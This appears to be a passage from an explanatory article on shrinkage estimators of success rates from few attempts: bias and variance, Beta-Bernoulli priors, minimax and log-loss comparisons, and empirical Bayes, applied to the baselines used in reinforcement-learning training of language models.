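# Estimating success rates from few attempts: shrinkage, bias and variance, and their use in training signals

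## What has to be estimated, and how little a few attempts reveal

Estimating a success rate means working out, from a limited number of tries, how likely the next try is to succeed. This is an old problem in statistics, which arises when doctors test a treatment on a few patients or a scout judges a player on ten shots. It now also arises in training large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, because developers train them on problems whose answers a computer can mark right or wrong. The model usually tries each problem only 2 to 16 times, and the training procedure treats the share of successes as the model's true chance of solving that problem. With so few tries, the share is often far from the true chance. A shrinkage estimator moves it part of the way towards a prior guess, which adds systematic error but reduces random error.

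### The success rate and the raw rate

A *task* is one problem that the learner attempts, and an *attempt* is one try at it, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. (Papers on language models say "prompt" and "rollout".) The *success rate*, p, is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds. Success is a matter of chance because a language model writes its answer piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random, so eight attempts at one task give eight different texts, some of which may be right and others wrong. The rate depends on both the learner and the task. For example, one model may solve an equation nine times in ten, while a weaker one almost never does.

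A developer can't observe p directly, so they estimate it by collecting N attempts, counting S successes and computing the *raw rate* S/N. Three successes in eight attempts give 0.375. We can judge an estimator by how it would behave over many repetitions of this process, each with N fresh attempts. Its *bias* is the gap between its average and the true p. Its *variance* is its average squared distance from its own average, and the square root of the variance, the *standard deviation*, gives the typical scatter in the same units as p. Its *mean squared error* (MSE) is its average squared distance from p.

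A line of algebra connects the three. Write q for the estimate and m for its average over the repetitions. Then

(q − p)² = (q − m)² + 2(q − m)(m − p) + (m − p)²

Now average both sides. The left side becomes the MSE and the first term on the right becomes the variance. The last term is the squared bias, which is a fixed number. The middle term vanishes, because m − p is fixed and q − m averages to zero by the definition of m. So

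MSE = bias² + variance

For the raw rate both parts are easy to find. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treat each result as a Bernoulli draw, which is a coin flip that lands on 1 with probability p. One result averages p, so S/N also averages p, and the bias is zero. A result of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the variance of one result is p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add, which gives S a variance of Np(1 − p), and dividing S by N divides the variance by N²:

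variance of the raw rate = p(1 − p)/N

Since the bias is zero, this is the MSE as well.

| Attempts N | Variance, p = 0.5 | Standard deviation, p = 0.5 | Variance, p = 0.2 | Standard deviation, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

For the task with p = 0.2 and eight attempts, the standard deviation of 0.14 is about 70% of the true success rate. The raw rate cannot equal 0.2, since the nearest values that eight attempts allow are 0.125 and 0.25. The learner fails all eight times in about 17% of cases, which gives a raw rate of 0, and succeeds three times or more in about 20% of cases, which gives a raw rate of at least 0.375. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many attempts, and bringing it down to 0.05 on a task with p = 0.5 takes 100 attempts.

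An unbiased estimator can be less accurate than a biased one. Suppose an estimator ignores the data and answers 0.5 for every task. It has no variance, and its bias is 0.5 − p. On a task with p = 0.3 its MSE is 0.2², or 0.04, while the raw rate from four attempts has an MSE of 0.0525. On a task with p = 0.1 its MSE is 0.16, far higher than the raw rate's 0.0225, so nobody should adopt it. But the first case shows that four attempts can give a worse estimate than a tolerable guess.

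### How pass/fail results train a language model

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open family of language models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and the rewards are verifiable when a program can check the answer: a correct answer earns a fixed reward and any other answer earns nothing. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned mostly in this way. For mathematics, a rule-based checker looked for the final answer in a prescribed place, such as a box. For programming, the developers ran the model's code against test cases. (The model also earned a reward for keeping to the required format.)

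To turn such rewards into learning, developers use a *policy gradient*. The policy is the learner's current way of producing answers, which for a language model means the model with its present parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. For any answer y to a task x, calculus gives the direction in which to move the parameters so that y becomes more likely. Mathematicians write this direction as ∇ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives y. The update is an average, over all attempts, of

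(r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here r is the attempt's reward, b is a reference value called the *baseline*, and the difference r − b is the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

With a baseline of b = 0, every success pushes its own answer up and failures do nothing. This works on average but is noisy. On a task that the learner solves nine times in ten, almost every attempt produces a strong push, even though success was expected. With b = 0.9, a success gets an advantage of only 0.1 and the rare failure gets −0.9. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, provided that b does not depend on the attempt it applies to. As *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) explains, this is because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1, so the baseline's pushes on those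 answers, weighted by their probabilities, cancel.

The standard baseline is the learner's expected reward on the task, which is p for a pass/fail reward. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Shrinking the Variance* that the baseline's accuracy matters because the average squared advantage equals the variance of the reward, which no baseline can remove, plus (b − p)², the squared error of the baseline.

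Since p is unknown, something has to stand in for it. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced the critic with repetition. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It has since become, according to *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), "a dominant paradigm" for training on verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of such training, gives a small example in which four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the two successes get an advantage of +1 and the two failures get −1. (Some versions divide by N − 1 when they compute the variance, which makes these ±0.87,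 and some skip the division by the standard deviation altogether.)

The mean of a group of zeros and ones is the raw success rate, so GRPO estimates a success rate for every task at every step. Kim and colleagues point out that errors in these estimates carry over directly into the advantages. In the earlier task with p = 0.2 and eight attempts, a success would have an advantage of 0.8/0.4 = 2 if p were known. If the group has one success, that success gets an advantage of 2.65, and if it has two, each gets 1.73. Both outcomes are ordinary for this task, and they differ by only one lucky attempt.

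### Why the groups stay small

Generating attempts takes up most of the time in this training. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that generation took 65 to 72% of the time of each training step. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, where outputs are long, more than 90%. Generation also has to be repeated after each update, because the update changes the policy and the old attempts came from the previous version.

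Each attempt takes more computation now that answers are longer. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer (a token is a word or part of one). *DeepSeek-R1* raised the limit to 65,536 tokens and used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, so a single update can require up to 33 million tokens.

Large runs still usually make 16 attempts per task. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on an NVIDIA model, reports 256 tasks and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports 32 or 64, both with 16 attempts per task. Eight attempts are also common. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), on a model for operations research, used eight on each of 32 tasks. Academic groups often make fewer. Zeng and colleagues made four attempts at each of 64 tasks, and Choi and colleagues made only two per task.

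Large groups also slow training, because a group is complete only when its slowest attempt finishes, as Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) note in *LE CRITIQUE*. Choi and colleagues give a statistical argument for small groups. For a fixed total number of attempts, the noise in the update has two parts. One depends only on that total, and the other grows in proportion to the number of attempts per task, because more attempts per task mean fewer different tasks. They compared one attempt at each of many tasks with eight attempts at each of an eighth as many, and the second arrangement gave noisier updates throughout. However, they used the same baselines for both, computed beforehand from eight separate attempts per task, so the test measures the effect of having fewer different tasks but not the benefit of the better baseline that a larger group would provide.

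It is less clear how much this matters for the finished model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) varied the group size from 8 to 32 while holding the total number of attempts constant, and their curves of performance against compute barely changed. There is little sign that developers are moving towards the hundred attempts that would give a precise estimate of p.

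### Groups in which every attempt agrees

The crudest failure of a small sample is a *uniform group*, in which all attempts succeed or all fail. All N succeed with probability p^N and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

chance of a uniform group = p^N + (1 − p)^N

If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all have the same outcome is p^N + (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.2 and N = 8 this is about 17%, almost always because every attempt fails. It is 41% with four attempts and 3% with 16. With eight attempts, the chance is under 1% when p is near 0.5, but it is much higher when p is near 0 or 1. *DRIFT* (2026), which derives the same formula, classes a task as medium difficulty only if at least 80% of its groups would contain both successes and failures. For groups of eight, this requires a success rate between about 0.18 and 0.82.

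When every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, each gets an advantage of zero, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. The group's success rate also looks more certain than any other group's, because the raw rate is exactly 0 or 1 and the variance computed from the group is zero. But a learner that succeeds one time in five will fail all eight of its attempts about 17% of the time.

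Uniform groups can make up most of a batch. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a run in which 85% of groups were uniform at the worst point. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) allows a rough estimate for another run, in which a model started with an average success rate of 0.071 and made eight attempts per task. If every task had had exactly that rate, 55% of groups would have been uniform at the first step. Any spread in difficulty raises that figure, because the formula curves upwards.

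These calculations assume that the attempts in a group are independent and share one p. Sampling from a frozen model satisfies both conditions. Large training systems can slightly violate the second. In the training of *Nemotron 3 Super*, the machines generating attempts received new parameters mid-attempt, so a single attempt could contain text from two versions of the model. Those machines could lag by at most one update.

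### Two uses, and a rate that moves

Developers also use success rates to choose training tasks. A task that the learner always or never solves teaches it little, so they look for tasks in between, often on the basis of very few attempts. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, with another model judging correctness. They kept only the problems that their starting model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. By the formula above, this filter discards a problem with p = 0.2 about 41% of the time and keeps one with p = 0.05 about 19% of the time.

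Adding up a problem's results over the whole of training would turn eight attempts into sixteen and then twenty-four, but p changes as the learner improves. In the run from *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the average success rate on training problems rose from 0.071 at the first step to 0.413 at step 50, and levelled off between 0.50 and 0.54 after about 150 steps. Each step used 128 problems from a set of roughly 17,000, so one pass through the set took more than 130 steps. By the time a problem from the first step came up again, its eight old results were from a learner whose average success rate was about a seventh of the current one.

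## Compute the Beta–Bernoulli estimate and find where it beats the raw rate

Shrinkage needs a prior guess and a rule for combining it with the data. Bayesian statistics provides both by treating the unknown p as a random quantity. A *prior* distribution describes which values of p are plausible before the attempts, and a *posterior* distribution describes which are plausible after them. For pass/fail results, the calculation takes a few lines. Knowing when the resulting estimate beats S/N is harder, because the same prior can cut the error by a third on one task and double it on another.

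### From pseudo-counts to an estimate

The usual prior for a success rate is the Beta distribution. Its density at p is proportional to

p^(α₀ − 1) · (1 − p)^(β₀ − 1)

The positive numbers α₀ and β₀ are *pseudo-counts*, which act like successes and failures that the developer imagines having seen before any real attempt. Their sum, n₀ = α₀ + β₀, is the *prior strength*, and the mean of the distribution is α₀/n₀. A stronger prior is narrower. *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, gives a standard deviation of 0.15 for the prior (5, 5) and 0.08 for (20, 20), both centred on 0.5. With the prior (1, 1), both exponents are zero, so the density is the same for every p.

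Now the learner makes N attempts and succeeds S times. If its success rate is p, the chance of that exact sequence of results is p^S · (1 − p)^(N − S), whatever order they came in. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by this chance and rescales the product so that it totals 1. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, which gives a posterior density proportional to

p^(α₀ + S − 1) · (1 − p)^(β₀ + N − S − 1)

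This is another Beta density, with the real successes added to α₀ and the real failures added to β₀. Its mean is therefore

estimate = (S + α₀)/(N + α₀ + β₀)

We use the posterior mean as the estimate because it minimizes the expected squared error under the posterior. For any estimate q, that error equals the posterior variance plus the squared distance from q to the posterior mean, and only the distance depends on q. *The Beta-Bernoulli Process*, a chapter of the online textbook *Random*, shows that the posterior mean is also the probability, under the model, that the next attempt will succeed.

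With the prior (1, 1) and eight attempts, three successes give an estimate of 0.4, where the raw rate is 0.375. Eight failures give 0.1, and eight successes give 0.9. To see the shrinkage, split the fraction in two:

estimate = (1 − w) · S/N + w · α₀/n₀, where w = n₀/(N + n₀)

The estimate is a weighted average of the raw rate and the prior mean, called the *target*, t, from here on. The target's weight, w, depends on the ratio of imaginary to real attempts. With the prior (1, 1), w is 1/2 for two real attempts, 1/3 for four, 1/5 for eight and 1/9 for sixteen.

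The textbook's example has a much stronger prior. A campaign manager has seen 30 polls that put a candidate's support around 45%, and chooses a Beta(45, 55) prior. A new poll then finds 30 supporters among 50 people, or 60%. The weight on the prior mean is 100/150, so the estimate is 50%.

The posterior variance is also useful when every attempt in a group has the same outcome. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, eight failures give a Beta(1, 9) posterior with a standard deviation of 0.09, whereas the standard deviation computed from the group alone is zero. Kim and colleagues rely on the posterior variance for their reward signal, and they also carry over discounted counts from earlier epochs to track a changing learner.

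### Bias, variance and the break-even region

To compare the estimate with the raw rate, hold p fixed and imagine drawing many groups of N attempts. The raw rate averages p, so the estimate averages (1 − w)p + wt. Subtracting p leaves the bias, w(t − p). The target is a constant and adds no variance, while multiplying the raw rate by 1 − w multiplies its variance by (1 − w)². Writing v for p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt, we get

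MSE = (1 − w)² · v/N + w² · (t − p)²

With eight attempts and the prior (1, 1), w is 0.2 and t is 0.5:

| True p | Bias | Bias² | Variance | MSE | MSE of the raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | +0.06 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | +0.09 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

The variance falls by 36% in every row. At p = 0.5 there is no bias, so the total error also falls by 36%. At p = 0.2 a small bias cancels about half of the gain. At p = 0.05 there is little variance to remove, and the bias makes the total error twice that of the raw rate.

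The break-even point follows from setting the two errors against each other. Shrinkage wins when the variance it removes exceeds the squared bias it adds. The variance removed is v/N times 1 − (1 − w)², which equals w(2 − w). Dividing both sides by w² and substituting for w gives a condition that holds for any Beta prior:

(t − p)² < (2/n₀ + 1/N) · v

The condition limits how far the target may lie from the true rate, measured in standard deviations of one attempt (√v). For n₀ = 2 and N = 8, the limit is about 1.06 standard deviations. At p = 0.2 that is a distance of 0.42, and the target of 0.5 is only 0.3 away, so the Beta–Bernoulli estimate beats the raw rate. At p = 0.05 the limit is 0.23 and the target is 0.45 away, so the raw rate is better. A weaker prior (smaller n₀) allows a target farther from the true rate because it pulls the estimate less toward the target.

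For a symmetric prior, α₀ = β₀ = a, the target is ½ and the squared miss (½ − p)² equals ¼ − v. The condition then has only one unknown, v, and rearranges to

p(1 − p) > a / (4(1 + a + a/N))

With N = 8 and a = 1, the right-hand side is 1/8.5, or 0.118. Solving the quadratic shows that the shrinkage estimate beats the raw rate for p between about 0.14 and 0.86.

*Bayesian-Agent* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same region for the prior (1, 1) while estimating how reliable an AI agent's written instructions are. The region runs from 0.092 to 0.908 with a single attempt and narrows toward 0.146 to 0.854 as the number of attempts grows. Going from two attempts per task to sixteen raises the lower edge only from 0.11 to 0.14. More attempts do reduce the difference in error between the two estimates, both inside and outside the region, because w falls.

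### Laplace, Jeffreys and the minimax choice

Three symmetric priors turn up again and again, and they differ only in a.

The Beta(1, 1) prior gives (S + 1)/(N + 2), called the *Laplace* estimate or the rule of succession. Laplace proposed it in his treatise on probability, and Mourtada (2025) counts it among the earliest Bayesian arguments in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*.

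The *Jeffreys* prior (½, ½) gives (S + ½)/(N + 1). Information theorists call this the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate, after two researchers who used it in data compression. The prior's density is U-shaped, with the most weight near 0 and 1 (Ng, 2010, *Notes on Bayesian Estimators for Bernoulli Distributions*). Its mean is still 0.5, so it pulls every estimate towards 0.5, though the prior is half as strong as Laplace's (1, 1).

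For the third choice, (√N/2, √N/2), the usual reference is Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*. They dropped the requirement that an estimate be unbiased and looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case error, which statisticians call *minimax*. The formula falls out of the MSE. For a symmetric prior,

MSE = (a² + (N − 4a²) · v) / (N + 2a)²

Setting a = √N/2 makes the coefficient of v zero. Because v is the only part of the error that depends on p, the error is then 1/(4(1 + √N)²) for every task, or 0.017 for eight attempts.

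Constant error alone doesn't make an estimator minimax, because the constant could be large. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) gives the rest of the argument. The posterior mean has the lowest possible error when averaged over its prior, Beta(√N/2, √N/2). Its error is 0.017 at every success rate, so any other estimator averages at least 0.017 over that prior. An estimator's worst error is at least as large as its average, so no estimator has a worst error below 0.017.

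For eight attempts the candidates compare as follows:

| | Raw rate | Jeffreys, a = ½ | Laplace, a = 1 | Minimax, a = 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w on 0.5 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Beats the raw rate for p between | – | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.14 and 0.86 | 0.16 and 0.84 |
| MSE at p = 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| MSE at p = 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| MSE at p = 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
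| Average MSE if every p is equally common | 0.0208 | 0.0175 | 0.0167 | 0.0171 |

Jeffreys is the cautious option. It gives up about half of Laplace's improvement over the raw rate at p = 0.5, but it adds much less error at p = 0.05. The minimax estimate reduces error at p = 0.5, where the raw rate is at its worst, but has almost three times the raw rate's error at p = 0.05. Its prior is worth √N imaginary attempts, so the prior grows with the group and the range of p where the estimate beats the raw rate narrows, as Hoff notes. That range is 0.2 to 0.8 with sixteen attempts and 0.29 to 0.71 with a hundred.

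Vos and Wu's *Estimators for the binomial distribution that dominate the MLE* (2010) gives a different reason to keep the value of a small, which is that an estimate should make the observed count the most likely one. An estimate passes this test if it lies between S/(N + 1) and (S + 1)/(N + 1), as the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates always do. Vos and Wu object to the popular "plus-four" rule (a = 2) because it gives 0.14 after no successes in ten attempts, and at that rate one success and two successes are each more likely than none. The minimax estimate for eight attempts also fails, because it gives 0.13 after eight failures, and at that rate the chance of one success is 39% and the chance of none is 33%.

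### What "more accurate" can mean

A developer who reads that shrinkage is more accurate should ask which of three statements the writer has in mind.

One way the Beta–Bernoulli estimate can beat the raw rate is by having lower error at a given p. It does so inside the break-even region but not outside it, and the developer cannot tell which side a task is on without knowing p. No choice of prior avoids this, because the raw rate is *admissible*, meaning that no other estimator does at least as well at every p and better at some. Every weighted average of the raw rate and a target strictly between 0 and 1 is also admissible.

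The posterior mean also has the lowest average MSE of any estimator over a population of tasks whose success rates follow the prior. If α and β are the prior's pseudo-counts, the average MSE is αβ/(n₀(n₀ + 1)N) for the raw rate and αβ/(n₀(n₀ + 1)(N + n₀)) for the posterior mean, which is lower by exactly the fraction w. With eight attempts, a uniform spread of tasks and the prior (1, 1), this is the 20% drop from 1/48 to 1/60 in the table.

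In another version of this result, Wu and colleagues show that for every possible S, the expected squared error of the posterior mean is lower than that of the raw rate by (S/N − estimate)², which is never negative. This expectation is over the posterior, so it assumes the prior is correct and doesn't guarantee that the estimate is better on every task. For example, after eight failures with the prior (1, 1), the estimate is 0.1 and the raw rate is 0, which gives the estimate an expected advantage of 0.01. But if the task's true success rate is p = 0.01, the raw rate is much closer.

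The remaining statement is that the worst-case error is lower. This needs no prior and no knowledge of p, but an estimate with a lower worst-case error can have a higher average error. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 11* show that the minimax estimate always has the lower worst-case error, but that for large N the raw rate has the lower average error over a uniform spread of tasks. The formulas put the crossover at 20 attempts, so with a uniform spread, the minimax estimate is better on both measures for groups of 2 to 16. If the tasks follow the bowl-shaped Jeffreys distribution, the raw rate already has the lower average error at eight attempts, 0.0156 against 0.0171.

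These statements don't guarantee that a system using the estimate will work better, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Wu and colleagues tested this on 40 financial-reasoning tasks. Their agent used past results to decide whether to keep, repair or discard its written instructions, and the control used the unsmoothed success rate in place of the posterior. On their own software, the posterior version solved 28 tasks with each of two DeepSeek models, while the control solved 15 and 18. On another group's software, the posterior version solved 21 and 26, and the control solved 21 and 23. The large gaps on their own software are hard to attribute to shrinkage alone, because the control runs often stopped before producing a valid answer, the posterior runs used more than twice as many tokens, and the posterior that guided the agent also took into account features such as the type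 of failure. The gap of three tasks on the other software is about what chance would produce.

### Very hard and very easy tasks

Shrinking towards a fixed target of 0.5 works badly when p is near 0 or 1, because the size of the bias w(½ − p) grows towards w/2 while the variance of the raw rate shrinks to 0. With eight attempts and the prior (1, 1), a task with p = 0.01 gets an average estimate of 0.108, more than ten times the true rate. The estimate's MSE is 0.0104, against 0.0012 for the raw rate. The bias is this large because the prior adds one success in two imaginary attempts, while the learner would need about a hundred real attempts, on average, to get one success.

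How much this matters depends on how many such tasks a batch contains. For a symmetric prior, the MSEs of both estimates are linear in v = p(1 − p), so the comparison over a whole batch depends only on the average v. The break-even value is therefore the same as for one task. With eight attempts per task and the prior (1, 1), shrinkage lowers the total error if the average v exceeds 0.118.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes a run in which the model began with an average success rate of 0.071. However difficulty varied across tasks, the average of p(1 − p) could not exceed 0.071 × 0.929, or 0.066. The raw rate's average MSE was therefore at most 0.008, while the Laplace estimate's would have been at least 0.010, so Laplace shrinkage would have raised the error at the start of the run. By step 50, the average success rate was 0.413, and the average of p(1 − p) could be as high as 0.24.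 Whether shrinkage would have lowered the error at that point depends on whether most tasks had success rates near the middle of the range or near 0 and 1.

The uniform prior does not fit such a batch. The textbook *Random* shows that if every p is equally common, then every count from 0 to N is equally common too. In groups of eight, 22% would therefore be all failures or all successes, since these are two of the nine possible counts. In the run above, the share of such groups at the first step was probably 55% or more.

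Some training systems apply the prior (1, 1) in these cases. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) replaces the raw rate with the posterior mean for tasks where all attempts failed or all succeeded, with the stated aim of getting a non-zero advantage. Whether this improves the estimate of p depends on which tasks end up in uniform groups. After eight failures, the posterior mean of 0.1 is closer to the truth than 0 if p is above 0.05, and further away if p is below it. The estimate therefore improves for a task with p = 0.2 where all eight attempts happened to fail, but for a task that the learner can't do at all, it is too high at every visit.

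More attempts reduce the problem only slowly. With sixteen per task, the Laplace estimate's MSE at p = 0.05 is still 1.6 times the raw rate's. Changing the target helps far more. With the same strength of 2 but a target of 0.07, the MSE at p = 0.05 with eight attempts drops to 0.004, below the raw rate's 0.006. Choosing such a target requires looking at many tasks together.

### When the loss is logarithmic

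All of this measures error by its square, which treats an estimate of 0 for a task with p = 0.05 as a minor slip. *Log loss* treats it as a disaster. It scores the estimate as a forecast: a forecast q costs −ln q if the next attempt succeeds and −ln(1 − q) if it fails. The lowest average cost goes to a forecast equal to p. The excess cost of any other forecast is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL), an identity that van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025) use in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*:

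excess = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If q is 0 and p is not, the excess is infinite. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, there is some chance that all N attempts fail and the raw rate is 0, so its expected excess is infinite. Any prior with positive pseudo-counts therefore beats the raw rate unless p is exactly 0 or 1.

Among the priors, the ranking also changes. For eight attempts the expected excess log loss is:

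| True p | Raw rate | Jeffreys, a = ½ | Laplace, a = 1 | a = 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | infinite | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | infinite | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | infinite | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.105 | 0.140 |

The prior that was minimax under squared error has the largest worst case of the three here, because this loss penalizes its errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. For the Laplace estimate, Mourtada gives an upper bound on the expected excess, which for pass/fail results is ln(1 + 1/(N + 1)). With eight attempts the bound is 0.105, the value in the bottom row, so the estimate reaches it when the task is impossible. For large groups the bound is close to 1/N, which is within a factor of two of the best achievable worst case, close to 1/(2N) according to van der Hoeven and colleagues. A variant that adds different amounts depending on the data attains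 that optimum.

The case for the Jeffreys prior is stronger when a forecaster predicts attempts one at a time and updates after each. Ng reports an earlier result that the Jeffreys prior's total excess log loss over N attempts is at most ½ log₂ N + 1 bits. His numerical experiments suggest a bound of log₂ N + 1 bits for the Laplace prior. If the learner always fails a task, the total excess loss over eight attempts is 2.3 bits with the Jeffreys prior and 3.2 with the Laplace prior.

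Vos and Wu avoid the infinities by swapping p and q, so that the formula measures the divergence of the true rate from the estimate. With ten attempts, the Jeffreys estimate still has lower risk than the raw rate under this measure, at least for every p between 0.045 and 0.955. Under squared error, it has lower risk only between 0.09 and 0.91.

All these figures are averages over many groups. Protecting against an unlucky group takes more smoothing, and Mourtada shows that the best pseudo-count grows with the confidence required. For pass/fail results at 99% confidence, his rule adds ln(100)/2, or about 2.3, to each count, while Laplace's rule adds 1. The theory determines the 2.3 only up to a constant factor.

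For a given prior, the posterior mean minimises both expected squared error and expected log loss, so the estimate is the same under either. The choice of loss does affect how badly the raw rate can do and which prior is the safest default. Squared error is the right measure for a policy-gradient baseline because, as Zeng and colleagues showed, it is the extra noise the baseline adds. Log loss suits an estimate that forecasts the next attempt, or one whose logarithm or reciprocal enters a later formula. Hoff describes a middle case, which divides the squared error by p(1 − p) so that an error of a given size counts more on very hard and very easy tasks. Under this loss, the raw rate has an expected loss of 1/N at every p and is the minimax estimator.

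## Set the prior from a whole batch of tasks

The prior (1, 1) did badly on very hard tasks because it pulled every estimate towards 0.5, regardless of the learner's actual success rate. One training step usually covers dozens of tasks, and their results together show roughly where the success rates lie and how widely they spread. *Empirical Bayes* means fitting the prior to those results, rather than guessing it, and then applying it to each task. *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference* (Morris, 1983) credits Robbins with the name and the early theory, and notes that Gini had solved the problem for success rates in 1911.

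### Noise and real differences

Raw rates differ between tasks because some tasks are harder than others, and also because a few attempts give a noisy reading of each. Let s be the variance of the true success rates across tasks. From here on, let v be the sampling noise, which is the variance of a raw rate around its own p, averaged over the tasks. The noise averages zero at every p, so the two add:

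variance of the raw rates = v + s

Now shrink every raw rate towards the batch mean m with the same weight w. The average of (m − p)² is s, so averaging the earlier MSE formula over the tasks gives

average MSE = (1 − w)² · v + w² · s

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = v/(v + s)

At this weight the average MSE is (1 − w) · v, so w is also the fraction of the raw rate's error that shrinkage removes. If all tasks are equally hard, s is 0 and every task should get the batch mean, but if the true differences are much larger than the noise, w is close to 0 and the raw rates barely change.

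A Beta prior leads to the same weight. Its variance is m(1 − m)/(n₀ + 1), a formula that *Derivations and Conjugate Priors (proportions)*, a tutorial on the method, uses to turn a spread into pseudo-counts. This variance is s, so m(1 − m) equals (n₀ + 1)s. The average of p(1 − p) over tasks is m(1 − m) − s, which is n₀s, and dividing by N gives v = n₀s/N. Therefore

w = v/(v + s) = (n₀/N)/(n₀/N + 1) = n₀/(n₀ + N)

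This is the weight that the posterior mean puts on its target. The prior strength, n₀ = N · v/s, does not depend on N, because v is inversely proportional to N. The same strength therefore works for a batch in which some tasks had four attempts and others sixteen. Holsbø and Perduca, in *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics*, use this property to estimate crime rates in Norwegian towns of very different sizes, where the estimates for the smallest towns move furthest towards the national mean.

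The derivation of w used only the mean and variance of the true rates, so it holds whatever their distribution, but Morris proves that the Beta is the safe one to assume. Among all distributions with a given mean and variance, the lowest achievable error is largest under the Beta, so a developer who assumes it will not do worse than expected.

A few attempts per task cannot reveal the exact shape of the prior. With N attempts per task, the distribution of success counts depends only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^N across tasks. The posterior mean also depends on the average of p^(N + 1), as Skibinsky and Rukhin (1989) point out in *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map*. Even a million tasks with four attempts each would therefore not determine the posterior mean without some assumption about the prior's shape.

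### A batch of 64 tasks, worked through

Suppose a learner makes four attempts at each of 64 tasks, with these results:

| Successes out of 4 | Number of tasks | Raw rate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.80 |

The raw rates have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.12. To find how much of the 0.12 is noise, take a task with raw rate r. The quantity r(1 − r)/(N − 1) averages p(1 − p)/N, which is the noise in that task's raw rate. (The divisor is N − 1 because r(1 − r) comes out slightly too small on average.) Averaging this quantity over the batch gives

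v = (m(1 − m) − variance of the raw rates)/(N − 1) = (0.24 − 0.12)/3 = 0.04

True differences between tasks account for the rest of the variance, so s = 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08. The weight on the prior mean is 0.04/0.12, or 1/3, and the prior strength is 4 × 0.04/0.08 = 2. With a mean of 0.4, the pseudo-counts are 0.8 successes and 1.2 failures. The estimate is 0.8/6 ≈ 0.13 for a task with no successes and 4.8/6 = 0.80 for a task with four. The average MSE falls from 0.04 to about 0.027.

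The developer can also check the fit. If success rates followed a Beta(0.8, 1.2) distribution, the expected numbers of tasks with 0 to 4 successes would be about 19, 14, 12, 10 and 8, which is very close to the table. A large surplus in one row would suggest that the success rates follow a different distribution.

Holsbø and Perduca fit the Beta distribution directly to the raw rates, treating their whole variance as s, a shortcut the tutorial also recommends. Here it gives a prior strength of 0.24/0.12 − 1 = 1, a weight of 1/5 and an average MSE of 0.029, which keeps about five sixths of the gain. The shortcut does more harm when the tasks are alike, because noise alone gives the raw rates a variance of about m(1 − m)/N. That limits the strength to about N − 1 and the weight to less than 1/2, even when the right weight is 1.

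### What Stein proved, and the baseball test

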